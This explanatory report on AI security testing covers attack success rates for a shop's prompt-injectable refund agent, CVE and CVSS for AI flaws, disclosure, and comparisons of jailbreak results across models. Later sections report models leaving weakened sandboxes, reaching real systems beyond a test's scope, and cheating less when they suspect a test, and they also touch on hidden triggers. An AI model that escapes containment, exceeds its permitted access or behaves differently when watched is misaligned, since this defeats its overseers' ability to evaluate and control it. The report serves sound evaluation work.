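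| Attempts (AI) | 2 successes in 50 attempts with varied messages; the first successful message, resent unchanged, worked 11 times in 50 |
| Cause | Unknown in the model; the payment service doesn't check who asked for the refund |
| Shop's rating | High, because anyone can send email and repeated attempts cost almost nothing |
| Advice | Accept a refund only if the order's owner requested it while logged in |
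| Status | Head of security informed the same day; supplier informed; retest due after the repair |

The record gives two success rates, 4 per cent for an attacker who tried varied messages and 22 per cent for that particular message. If the supplier resends the message once to check the report, the attack will probably fail. Even ten attempts would all fail about 8 per cent of the time, so the supplier should make more than ten before dismissing the report.

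### Storage, reports and repairs

Test records would help an attacker, so Scarfone and colleagues want assessors to encrypt them, keep them apart from the everyday network and limit who can read them. Once nobody needs the records, assessors should destroy them securely, since ordinary deletion leaves recoverable data. Some organisations don't let outside assessors keep any data after the final report.

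The text of a successful attack on a model can stay dangerous for longer than an exploit for server software that everyone has patched, and it may also work on other companies' models. But the shop needs that text for later tests. Under its plan, the shop deletes all transcripts after 90 days, so it would have nothing to resend when the supplier changes the model six months later. The shop could amend the plan to keep the successful messages and their settings, and delete the rest.

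Every finding in the report should come with a recommendation, which may be technical, such as installing a patch, or organisational, such as changing the patch management process. Different readers may need different versions of the report. The shop's managers need to know what a stranger could do and what the repair would cost, its engineers need the full record, and the model supplier needs the transcript but not a description of the shop's network. Internal reports should also contain a plan of action and milestones, which turns each finding into specific, measurable tasks.

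The organisation should try each repair on a test system, get the owner's approval, apply it and then verify it, for example with a retest. If the payment service now rejects every refund that the order's owner didn't request, a few attempts will confirm it. A repair to the model is harder to verify. If the shop only rewrote the system prompt and the rewrite had no effect, there would be about a 13 per cent chance that 50 new attempts with varied messages all failed. Resending the message that worked 22 per cent of the time is a more sensitive check, but if it stops working, the rewrite may have blocked only that wording.

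### How CVE and CWE name flaws

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) gives each known flaw in a product an identifier, so that suppliers, customers and scanner makers can refer to the same flaw. CVE numbering authorities assign the identifiers. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules*, many of these authorities are suppliers that cover their own products, and others are researchers, coordinators or bug bounty companies. Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists kinds of flaw.

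Sinha and colleagues want AI security to distinguish between attack classes and working instances. This distinction is already partly in use, because CWE has had an entry for prompt injection, CWE-1427, since 2024. *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists 32 vulnerabilities under that entry.

One of them, published on 25 November 2026, is a flaw in Amazon's Kiro Web. Crafted content could let an outsider run commands in a subscriber's development environment, but only when the agent used certain models. Amazon fixed its product, and customers didn't need to do anything. The record formally lists only Kiro Web as affected. Its written description names five models as examples, but software that matches CVEs to a company's inventory would probably miss them there. Version numbers work better for a 2024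 prompt-injection flaw in GitLab, a code management platform. CIRCL's record gives three ranges of affected versions, so customers can tell whether they need to update.

The categories are still rough. A note on CWE-1427 says that jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections, which arrive in third-party material, may need a different entry. CWE-1426 may fit the refund agent better, since Cisco describes it as covering the failure to validate AI-generated output properly. The count of 32 also needs checking, because it includes a flaw in the IBM i operating system whose description doesn't involve a language model. That description fits CWE-427, which concerns how programs search for the files they load, so somebody probably typed an extra digit.

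People also disagree about which AI flaws should get a CVE. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* points out that CVE policy requires a weakness in a product that violates confidentiality, integrity or availability. NVIDIA compares a jailbroken model to the database in an SQL injection, which works as designed while the fault lies in the application that passes it unchecked input. It argues that a CVE for each model that can be jailbroken would only repeat that models in general can be jailbroken. NVIDIA makes an exception for a model that someone has deliberately poisoned, because users can identify that file and stop using it.

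The CVE Board (2025) heard a similar view that October from its AI working group, which had drafted a playbook on when to assign CVEs to AI flaws. The group emphasised that most problems arise in applications.

This view suits the refund agent, since a check in the payment software would stop the attack. It suits a plain chatbot less well, because a chatbot has little software around the model to repair. The Kiro Web flaw also depended on which model the agent used, so an identifier tied to a model version could sometimes be useful to customers. Zafran, a security vendor, argues that the lack of identifiers for AI-specific problems slows repairs.

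### What CVSS measures

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, the base score has two parts. For a flaw whose effects stay within the vulnerable component, they are:

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

exploitability = 8.22 × V × K × P × U

C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and each is 0 for none, 0.22 for low or 0.56 for high. The other four letters stand for how the attacker reaches the target, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs and whether it requires a user to act. The base score is the sum of the two parts, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10, but it is zero if the impact is zero.

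Amazon rated all three losses high for the Kiro Web flaw, which gives an impact of 5.87. The exploitability is 2.84, so the base score is 8.8. Amazon scored the same flaw 7.5 under version 4.0, which also accounts for whether an attack requires particular conditions.

The shop's finding is harder to score. The attacker works over the internet and needs no account or help from staff, and an £80 refund is a low loss of integrity. If the attack counts as simple, the score is 5.3, or medium. If it counts as complex because success depends partly on chance, the score is 3.7, or low. The formula has no setting between simple and complex, and no input for a success rate of 4 per cent.

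A jailbreak can score zero even if it helps with a serious crime, because it may cause none of the three losses in the formula. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) avoided this by counting some loss of confidentiality for each of eight jailbreaks. It used three language models as raters, and its scores ranged from 5.4 to 8.2. For three of the jailbreaks, applying the standard formula to the printed ratings gives 5.8, 5.8 and 3.7, but the paper reports 7.2, 7.2 and 5.4. The paper averaged the raters' scores, which may explain the difference.

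*LLM in the Middle* (2025) gives another example of what CVSS leaves out. CVSS gives an insider threat the same severity whether a company runs a model on its own machines or on somebody else's. It has optional settings for an organisation's own circumstances, but the organisation has to fill them in.

Scarfone and colleagues recommend looking up scores in NIST's National Vulnerability Database. The Hacker News (2026) reported in April that NIST would no longer routinely add its own score when the numbering authority had already given one. For many flaws that authority is the supplier, so readers will see only the supplier's rating of its own product.

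### Schemes made for AI

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) adapts CVSS to agents. Spektion, a security vendor, says AIVSS combines a CVE's base score under CVSS 4.0 with a score for the risks the agent adds, a threat multiplier and a mitigation factor. Huang, in *Decoding the Future of AI Security*, lists autonomy, goal manipulation and weaknesses in multi-agent systems among the additions. AIVSS could therefore give different scores to two email assistants that use the same model if only one of them can send mail. However, it has no base score to start from when a jailbreak has no CVE. AIVSS is also unfinished. Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 in March, in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, and it was still the current version in the middle of that year.

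MITRE, the nonprofit that maintains CVE and CWE, also runs ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. ATLAS provides names for what attackers do, while CVE identifies flaws and CVSS rates their severity. The shop's security staff can look up related techniques and cases if the report uses the ATLAS name for indirect prompt injection. By 2026 ATLAS also accepted incident reports on a 53-field form, the longest of the 12 forms that Longpre and colleagues surveyed.

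Opponents of separate AI schemes object to rebuilding institutions that cybersecurity already has, and the Kiro Web record supports them. Amazon filed the flaw under both prompt injection and a conventional weakness, operating-system command injection. Two separate catalogues might each describe only half of the attack. But CVE does not cover harms that involve no security flaw, such as a chatbot giving a distressed customer dangerous advice, so AI incident databases are still needed for those.

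### Who needs to hear about a flaw

Coordinated disclosure means telling those who can fix a flaw before telling the public, on an agreed timetable. The finder reports the flaw privately, the supplier confirms and repairs it, and then one or both publish the details. Many finders give the supplier 90 days before publishing. If a flaw affects several suppliers, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon can contact them all.

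The disclosure timetable assumes that the flaw can be repaired. Sinha and colleagues suggest that AI flaws with no patch may need longer disclosure periods and involve more parties, especially when anyone can download the model. A deadline is still useful, because companies that use the model can reduce its permissions before the attack becomes public.

Some flaws also affect models from several developers. In 2023, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and other researchers found that an unusual kind of request made ChatGPT reproduce passages it had memorised from its training data, including personal details. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. OpenAI patched the flaw, but Google later released models with the same vulnerability, as Sinha and colleagues report.

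They suggest that better coordination could have prevented this. But several of the people who discovered the flaw worked at Google DeepMind, so just warning Google might not have been enough. Someone also had to test the new models for the flaw, which was already known from a competitor's product.

Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, so a finder may have to report the same flaw to each developer on a different form. Only three of the 12 systems they surveyed allow anonymous reports. Only two include a question about whether the finder has published the flaw or is about to, although recipients said they need this information to decide which reports to handle first.

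Their own form, FLARE-AI, has six required fields and up to 30 in all. The finder first reports whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could exploit it maliciously and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The finder can then send one report to many developers, agencies and databases, or download it. The system stores no reports by default, which makes it less attractive to attackers looking for unrepaired flaws. Security researchers have tried prototypes on flaws they had found earlier, but these trials don't show whether the form will lead to more reports or faster repairs.

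AI companies that find flaws in other people's software may follow a much shorter timetable. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would let them assign CVEs to these flaws if they supply reproducible evidence, have people validate it and notify the supplier before disclosing the flaw publicly. If the supplier isn't a numbering authority, the company could publish a CVE record after 72 hours unless another authority has already done so.

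### Protecting researchers

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper also led by Longpre, proposed that researchers use standard flaw reports and follow agreed rules of engagement. It also proposed that AI developers run disclosure programmes that cover more than security flaws and protect researchers legally, and that a shared system pass reports to everyone affected. Majumdar and colleagues describe how such a system could use tags. For instance, Meta could subscribe to reports tagged with the name of its Llama model, and a government agency could subscribe to those tagged as affecting cybersecurity.

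Legal protection matters because many useful tests break a product's terms of use. Sinha and colleagues note that leading AI providers' usage policies often don't protect good-faith security research. A researcher who reports a jailbreak could lose their account or face a lawsuit. A developer that offers a "safe harbour" promises not to punish researchers who follow its rules, such as reporting flaws promptly and not exposing other users' data. These rules make it harder for a malicious user to claim afterwards that an attack was research.

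This promise binds only the developer, not a prosecutor or a customer whose data the researcher exposed. It also can't protect someone who keeps child sexual abuse material as evidence, since possession alone may be a crime. Only one of the 12 existing systems in Longpre and colleagues' comparison gives guidance on such material. FLARE-AI refers these cases to the appropriate authorities and doesn't accept them through its normal form.

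### What developers publish and document

Developers of leading models usually publish a system card with each major release. The card describes the model and its safeguards, summarises tests by staff and outsiders, and lists known weaknesses, often with success rates for jailbreaks and prompt injections. It seldom contains full transcripts or attack texts, so readers can't repeat most of the tests. Developers have good reason to withhold working attacks, but that reason doesn't apply to the number of attempts or the rule for judging whether an attack succeeded.

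Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, commit to disclosing more, though mostly to regulators. The code gives them a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign its transparency chapter fill in a standard form about each model's design, training data, computing power and energy use. They give the relevant parts to companies that build on the model, and to the EU's AI Office on request.

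The code's safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models, which the Act treats as a possible systemic risk. Their developers send the AI Office a report, and the public gets at most a summary of it. The report explains why the developers consider the risks acceptable, how they tested the model and what safeguards they added. It also includes any available reports from independent evaluators and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples are enough to show what a test looked like but far too few to check a success rate, so the AI Office can ask for more.

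## Comparing results between models, versions and testers

If the shop wants to replace the model behind its refund agent, it may find two system cards that each report a 5 per cent success rate for prompt injection. It needs to know how each developer measured that rate before it treats the two models as equally secure.

### What has to match

Two attack success rates are comparable if the testers matched the six items in this table, or know how much the differences matter.

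| Item | What a mismatch can do |
|---|---|
| Goals | If one test includes requests that the policy allows, the model that took it looks worse |
| Attacker effort | Attacks written for one model and replayed on another make the second look stronger |
| Access | Testers who can read the system prompt or the weights find more failures |
| Number of attempts | More attempts at each goal mean more goals achieved |
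| Judge | A stricter judge gives a lower rate for the same responses |
| Safeguards | A model without its filters looks weaker than the same model with them |

A fair test gives testers the same number of hours, or of candidate attacks, for each model and lets them use whatever works best on it, because real attackers adapt to their target. The prompts will therefore rarely be identical across models.

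Whether two models should be tested with the same safeguards depends on what the client wants to know. A researcher comparing two training methods should switch off the filters around both models. If the shop is choosing between a rented model with filters and a downloaded one without, it should test each as it would use it. The result then applies to the two products, but may not hold for the models alone.

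Chouldechova and colleagues liken an attack success rate to the survival rate in a medical trial. Red teamers make a few hundred attempts to estimate how often such attacks would succeed in general, just as doctors study a few hundred patients to estimate how well a treatment would work for others. Red teamers therefore have to define the wider population of attacks by stating what counts as success and what goals, resources and access attackers might have.

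The researchers set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. Conceptual coherence means that it makes sense to compare the quantities the testers are estimating. For example, if one drug's two-year survival rate is higher than another's three-year rate, that doesn't show the first drug is better. Measurement validity means that each test accurately measures what it is supposed to measure. Confidence intervals can't fix a comparison that fails either condition, because they account only for chance variation.

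Huang and colleagues' 2023 comparison did not measure the two methods in the same way, because it scored one on the best of 392 responses and its rival on a single response. The rival method produced 500 successive versions of each prompt and used only the last. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that scoring the rival on the best of 392 of those versions would have been fairer.

Other comparisons lack measurement validity because the judge makes different errors on different models. In 2024, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion tried their jailbreak on two Claude models and scored the responses with two judges. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24 per cent for Claude Haiku and 40 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64 and 36 per cent, which reverses the ranking. Claude 2.1 also had a distinctive way of responding safely that both judges often misclassified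 as compliance, an error the researchers rarely saw with other models. Using the same judge for every model therefore does not guarantee a valid comparison, and Chouldechova and colleagues ask testers to publish the judge's error rates for each model.

A comparison that doesn't meet these conditions can still support a conclusion. If testers spend twice as long attacking model A as model B and still succeed less often against A, the extra time strengthens the evidence that A is harder to attack. Dziemian and colleagues defend the ranking from their public competition, in which participants chose which of the anonymous models to attack. They note that most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, that models with more attackers didn't have clearly higher or lower success rates, and that the ranking stayed largely stable throughout. This is good evidence for the large differences between models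 but weaker evidence for the small ones, because a few very skilled people may have spent more time on some models than on others.

Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red teaming that only looks for examples of failure, because it doesn't need a rate. For tests that do produce rates, they warn that later readers often can't correct a bad comparison because few testers keep detailed enough records.

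### Two rates of 5 per cent

Suppose the shop is choosing between three models, and each developer tested its model against the same 100 attack goals, with 50 attempts at each. Developer A counts attempts and reports that 5 per cent succeeded. Developer B counts goals and reports that its testers achieved 5 per cent of them at least once. Developer C also counts goals and reports 20 per cent. The last two columns convert each figure, assuming that all goals are equally hard.

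| Model | Reported rate (%) | What the developer counted | Successful attempts (%) | Goals achieved in 50 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Attempts | 5 | 92 |
| B | 5 | Goals | 0.1 | 5 |
| C | 20 | Goals | 0.4 | 20 |

Models A and B tie for first place on reported rates, at 5 per cent each, and model C comes last. The order changes when the models are ranked by the share of goals achieved: B comes first, C second and A a distant third.

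Goals are rarely equally hard, so A's true figure is probably below 92 per cent. Its testers succeeded in 250 of 5,000 attempts. If all 250 successes came from five goals, with every attempt at those goals succeeding, the testers would have achieved 5 per cent of the goals, the same as for B. Any other distribution makes A worse than B. The order of A and C is less certain, because A would do better than C if its successes were spread over fewer than 20 goals. Developer A could settle this by publishing the number of successes for each goal.

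### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

On 30 September 2025, CAISI, NIST's AI centre, published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, only some of which concerned security. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, when CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

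CAISI also found that agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and gave away login details. A buyer can't work out from the ratio alone how often either kind of agent fails, since rates of 1 and 12 per cent have the same ratio as 8 and 96 per cent.

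TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the models' weights itself rather than using the developers' online services. That can be true only of DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, because outsiders can't download GPT-5 or Opus 4. The testers therefore had different access to different models. The safeguards may have differed too, because a downloaded model comes without any filters the developer runs on its online service. The comparison suits a company that would host DeepSeek's model itself, but is less relevant to users of DeepSeek's app. Minor differences in judging couldn't explain a gap of 94 to 8, although filters might account for part of it.

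The US government had an interest in the result. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, and President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed it to evaluate leading Chinese models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report made clear that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". His comments are a reason to want enough detail for others to repeat the tests, though they are not evidence that CAISI's figures are wrong.

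CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) describes its methods in detail and reports some good security results for a Chinese model. The hijacking test used private scenarios with four malicious tasks, which the testers hid in emails, calendar events or documents. They started with 31 publicly known attacks. For each model, task and hiding place, they found which attack worked best on one set of scenarios, then measured its success on another set. The search was therefore equally thorough for every model, but the chosen attack could differ. None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

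CAISI then used an automated attacker to develop new attacks for each model, and plotted the success rate of the best attack so far against the number of attacks tried. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more tries than the other downloadable models, but fewer than the American models that can't be downloaded. Testing with only the public attacks would have missed its remaining weakness. CAISI repeated each search five times, but for only one malicious task and one hiding place, so the ranking may not hold for other tasks or hiding places.

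CAISI tested the American models with the filters that customers get, and ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with no added filters, as a company that downloaded it might. It warned that Z.ai's online service might give different results. As with DeepSeek, the comparison is between products as customers would use them. The comparison covers only attacks through prompts, although anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 can also retrain it to stop refusing requests.

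CAISI switched off the American models' filters for its capability tests, so that refusals wouldn't hide what the models could do. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used the same arrangement to assess another Chinese model, Kimi K3. The two institutes found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to develop exploits. This doesn't show that American safeguards are better, because the institutes tested the American models without their filters.

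The result of a comparison can also depend on the choice of benchmarks. In April, CAISI (2026) evaluated the capabilities of DeepSeek V4 Pro, but not its security. The model performed about as well as American models released two months earlier on benchmarks DeepSeek chose, but its performance was closer to that of a model released eight months earlier on CAISI's benchmarks. CAISI had fixed its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't choose them to suit the result. However, its chart of this difference shows only benchmarks on which DeepSeek's model lagged.

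Part of the gap might exist because DeepSeek's model was trained on public test questions. It scored 74 per cent on a public set of programming problems, close to the 79 per cent of Anthropic's Opus 4.6. On a private programming test that CAISI built, DeepSeek's model scored 44 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 60 per cent. But OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini dropped slightly more than DeepSeek's model, from 73 to 41 per cent, so the private test may simply be harder for less capable models.

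CAISI noted that its political censorship scores for Kimi K2 Thinking were not directly comparable with those in its earlier DeepSeek report, because it had since added questions to the test.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models, and published the results in August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and reported the results alongside those of four of its own models. Both companies relaxed some of their models' filters for the tests. OpenAI said it wasn't aiming for an exact comparison, because the companies had different access to each other's models and knew their own much better.

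In one test, human testers clearly put more effort into attacking some models than others. The test used conversations meant to get a model to break its standing instructions. The testers had developed these by attacking particular models, and OpenAI replayed them unchanged to the others. The two Claude models did best, slightly ahead of OpenAI's o3. OpenAI said this was unsurprising because the attacks had targeted its own models. The result is only weak evidence that Claude was more secure.

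The Claude models were worse at resisting jailbreaks than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. But in one of these tests the automated judge made errors, and Claude was level with o3 once OpenAI accounted for them. A simple test of whether models would reveal a password couldn't rank the strongest models, because o3 and both Claude models got perfect scores.

Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that o3 behaved most robustly in Anthropic's tests, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini complied more often with misuse requests. Yet o4-mini looked strong in OpenAI's jailbreak tests. These results are compatible because the two companies were testing different things.

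OpenAI and Anthropic sell competing models, and each used its own tests. OpenAI published results in which Claude beat its models, and Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 robust, so neither simply favoured itself. But OpenAI had released GPT-5 by the time the results came out, and in its post it repeatedly presented GPT-5 as better where the older models were weak.

The competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed was a later and larger comparison, and rival developers took part. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta helped design the scenarios, and developers were among the sponsors. The organisers hid the models' names, but three models couldn't process images and so skipped the eight scenarios in which an agent operates a computer through screenshots. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 16.2 per cent of attempts in these scenarios, compared with 8.9 per cent in scenarios that used text-based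 tools. Its overall rate therefore exaggerates how much weaker it was than the models that skipped the screenshot scenarios.

The ranking also depended on the set of attacks. In the competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the weakest model by a wide margin. When the researchers later replayed 2,679 successful attacks on every model, the attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro 45 per cent of the time, less often than on Qwen3 VL (53 per cent) or Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51 per cent). Claude Opus 4.5 was the strongest in both tests.

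### Retesting after an update

SP 800-115 treats an assessment as a snapshot of a system's security. The owner of a server usually knows when its configuration changes, but a company that rents a model may not, because the supplier can update the model, adjust a filter or change how a tool works without telling it. The shop should therefore retest its refund agent after each announced update and at regular intervals.

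Replaying saved attacks can show whether an old weakness has returned, but small improvements are hard to measure this way. The shop would need about 1,100 attempts on each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the attack success rate from 4 to 2 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If the supplier has retired the old version, the shop can't run more attempts on it.

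If the judge is a rented model, it may have changed as well. To check, the shop can have the current judge rescore a sample of the old transcripts. If the new scores differ from the originals, a change in the judge may explain some of the apparent change in the agent.

A lower success rate on saved attacks may mean only that the developer has trained the model to resist those attacks. After Gray Swan's competition, each developer involved received the attacks on its own models and on downloadable ones. Gray Swan expects developers to train defences on them, and has held back part of the data to protect the benchmark.

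Testers can check whether an update has made an agent harder to attack, or has only blocked known attacks, by developing new attacks against both versions with equal effort. Suppose the success rate of the shop's saved attacks falls from 5 to 1 per cent after an update. If testers then spend two days developing new attacks against each version and succeed 5 per cent of the time on both, the update has only blocked the old attacks. If the new attacks also succeed much less often on the updated version, the agent has probably become harder to attack.

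Dziemian and colleagues' replayed attacks allow a real comparison between versions. They worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro 45 per cent of the time and on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, 16 per cent. The comparison slightly favours Gemini 3 Pro, because some of the attacks came from people attacking Gemini 2.5 Pro, whereas Gemini 3 Pro wasn't in the competition. But the researchers took at most nine attacks per scenario from each model, so no more than 369 of the 2,679 attacks came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even without those, its rate would be above a third. Gemini 3 Pro therefore resists these attacks much better, though people who set out to attack it might find others that work.

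Settings can also affect the result. The same attacks worked on Kimi K2 30 per cent of the time with extended reasoning and 35 per cent without it. If a supplier turned extended reasoning off to save money, its customers' agents might become easier to hijack even though the model was the same.

### NIST's tests on unseen data

In July 2026, NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen. Under the programme's plan (NIST, 2026), data providers supply an original dataset that others can't access, along with a task to perform on it, and model providers submit models for testing. NIST runs the tests in an isolated environment, scores all the models on a task in the same way, and will publish a leaderboard that includes the uncertainty of each score.

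This design ensures that models face the same tasks and scoring and that developers can't train on the questions. NIST also has no model to sell, although Lutnick's department oversees the agency.

NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* started with only three tests and results from one model, so it couldn't yet compare models. The tests involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST hopes to expand to hundreds of tasks, datasets and fields, at a pace that depends on its capacity and on how many organisations take part.

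NIST's plan for AITE concerns how well models perform useful tasks, although Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) describes it as focused on safety. None of the first three tests is a security test. Even if NIST added hidden security questions, they would be a static test set, not an adaptive attack. Testing a submitted model also leaves out the tools and permissions around it in a finished product. Participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects a poor result can choose not to take part.

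CAISI's hijacking test is better suited to comparing security because it combines private scenarios with attacks developed for each model. But it runs every model in the same simulated office, so the shop would still have to test its own refund agent.

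## What a clean result does not rule out

Suppose the shop repairs its payment service, replaces the model behind its refund agent and has the testers make another 300 attempts, all of which fail. The upper bound on the success rate then applies only to attacks like those, under the conditions of the test. The agent may still behave differently when nobody is testing it, or respond badly to an input the testers didn't try.

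### Systems prepared for the test

SP 800-115 lists "lack of realism" among the difficulties of an assessment. Users and administrators who know that assessors are coming sometimes tighten their settings and usually restore the old ones afterwards, so the report may be accurate only for the days of the test. Scarfone and colleagues suggest giving no advance notice, and note that many organisations supplement announced assessments with occasional unannounced ones.

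Assessors also avoid techniques that could halt a system, and they often have to test critical systems outside working hours. A clean report therefore gives little evidence of how a system would handle a disruptive attack at the busiest time of day.

The same problem can arise at the model's supplier. The shop gives the supplier the testers' account identifiers so that the supplier won't block them as criminals, but the supplier could also apply stricter filters to those accounts. If the supplier's senior managers agree, the testers can repeat some attempts from accounts that its technical staff don't know about.

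Withholding notice from staff doesn't help if the product itself reacts to test conditions. In 2015, US regulators accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during those tests. Researchers had noticed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads.

### Test recognition

Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model can learn to notice or suspect that it is being tested without anyone intending it.

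Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 and rated its risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a test in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate the model from other systems. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 39 per cent for the earlier Mythos 5. Compared with other recent Claude models, it also more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic said makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

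The difference between 3.1 and 3.3 per cent is negligible. Even with 1,000 scenarios per model, chance would often produce a larger difference. The fall from 39 per cent is too large to be due to chance in a test of any reasonable size, but it has at least two possible explanations. Mythos 5.2 may be less inclined to leave a sandbox, or it may be better at spotting a staged opportunity. Because the testers had weakened the sandbox, the result also doesn't show whether a properly built sandbox would contain the model.

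According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic's system card also reports that in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and this affected a concrete choice. The figure was 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. An investigator examined each transcript with tools that read part of the model's internal state, and a judge then scored it. The post argues that the card's confusing wording and incomplete results leave the true prevalence unclear.

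In the same post, cheema also complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how recognising a test changes the model's behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gives a tentative estimate for Fable 5.2, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes as the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with extra safeguards. The experiment used a honeypot, a task that offers an obvious chance to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent.

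This result comes from a few days' work on one honeypot, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Fable 5.2 also cheated close to 0 per cent of the time in almost all the other honeypots, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task that had real flaws in its scoring. One would expect this pattern from a model that can tell honeypots from ordinary tasks.

Whether the model recognises a scenario as a test could greatly affect the 3.1 per cent figure. The table shows how often the model would have to leave the sandbox in scenarios it doesn't recognise as tests to produce that overall rate. All figures are percentages.

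| Scenarios recognised as tests | Rate in the others, if the model never leaves when it recognises a test | Rate in the others, if recognition cuts the rate to a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 43 | 5.4 | 4.7 |
| 90 | 31 | 11 |

These figures show that the sandbox result is reassuring only if the model recognised at most a modest share of the scenarios, or if recognition had little effect on what it did. They aren't estimates for Mythos 5.2, because the 43 per cent comes from a different test, the 90 per cent is hypothetical and the reduction to a fifth comes from the single honeypot.

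Recognising a test could also make a model behave worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration connected it to the open internet. A model that believes a real network is part of an exercise has less reason to hold back, so a test may overstate some kinds of misbehaviour.

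### How far a test can be unannounced

Even if testers don't tell a model that it is being tested, it may work this out from its environment. UK AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on the institute's research platform. Despite initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

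Some automated audits use a second model to simulate the user and the results of tool calls. If the target's output expresses suspicion of a test, the second model can rewind the conversation and try another approach. This produces transcripts with less open suspicion, but the target may still suspect a test without saying so.

A more realistic environment can also make a test more dangerous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards of Anthropic's general-release models. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI no longer allows internet access by default in such tests.

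The payment service limits what the agent can do, so the shop can test its live agent more safely. With senior management's approval, testers could write to the agent from ordinary customer accounts and try to get improper refunds, but only on orders they had placed themselves. The agent would handle their messages among real customers' mail, with its usual filters and staff. But the testers could make only a few dozen attempts without disrupting the business, and they couldn't try to get other customers' data.

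Reading an agent's logs from ordinary use avoids staging a test, but a search of logs can also miss incidents. Anthropic first looked for unauthorised access in about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents. The AI agent it used to find the relevant transcripts had missed a set that included a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. It is much better evidence than the first search, but it still depends on the scan having flagged the right transcripts.

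### Hidden triggers

A hidden trigger is an input, such as a phrase or a date, that sets off behaviour the model doesn't otherwise show. An attacker can plant one by poisoning the training data, and a model may also acquire one by accident.

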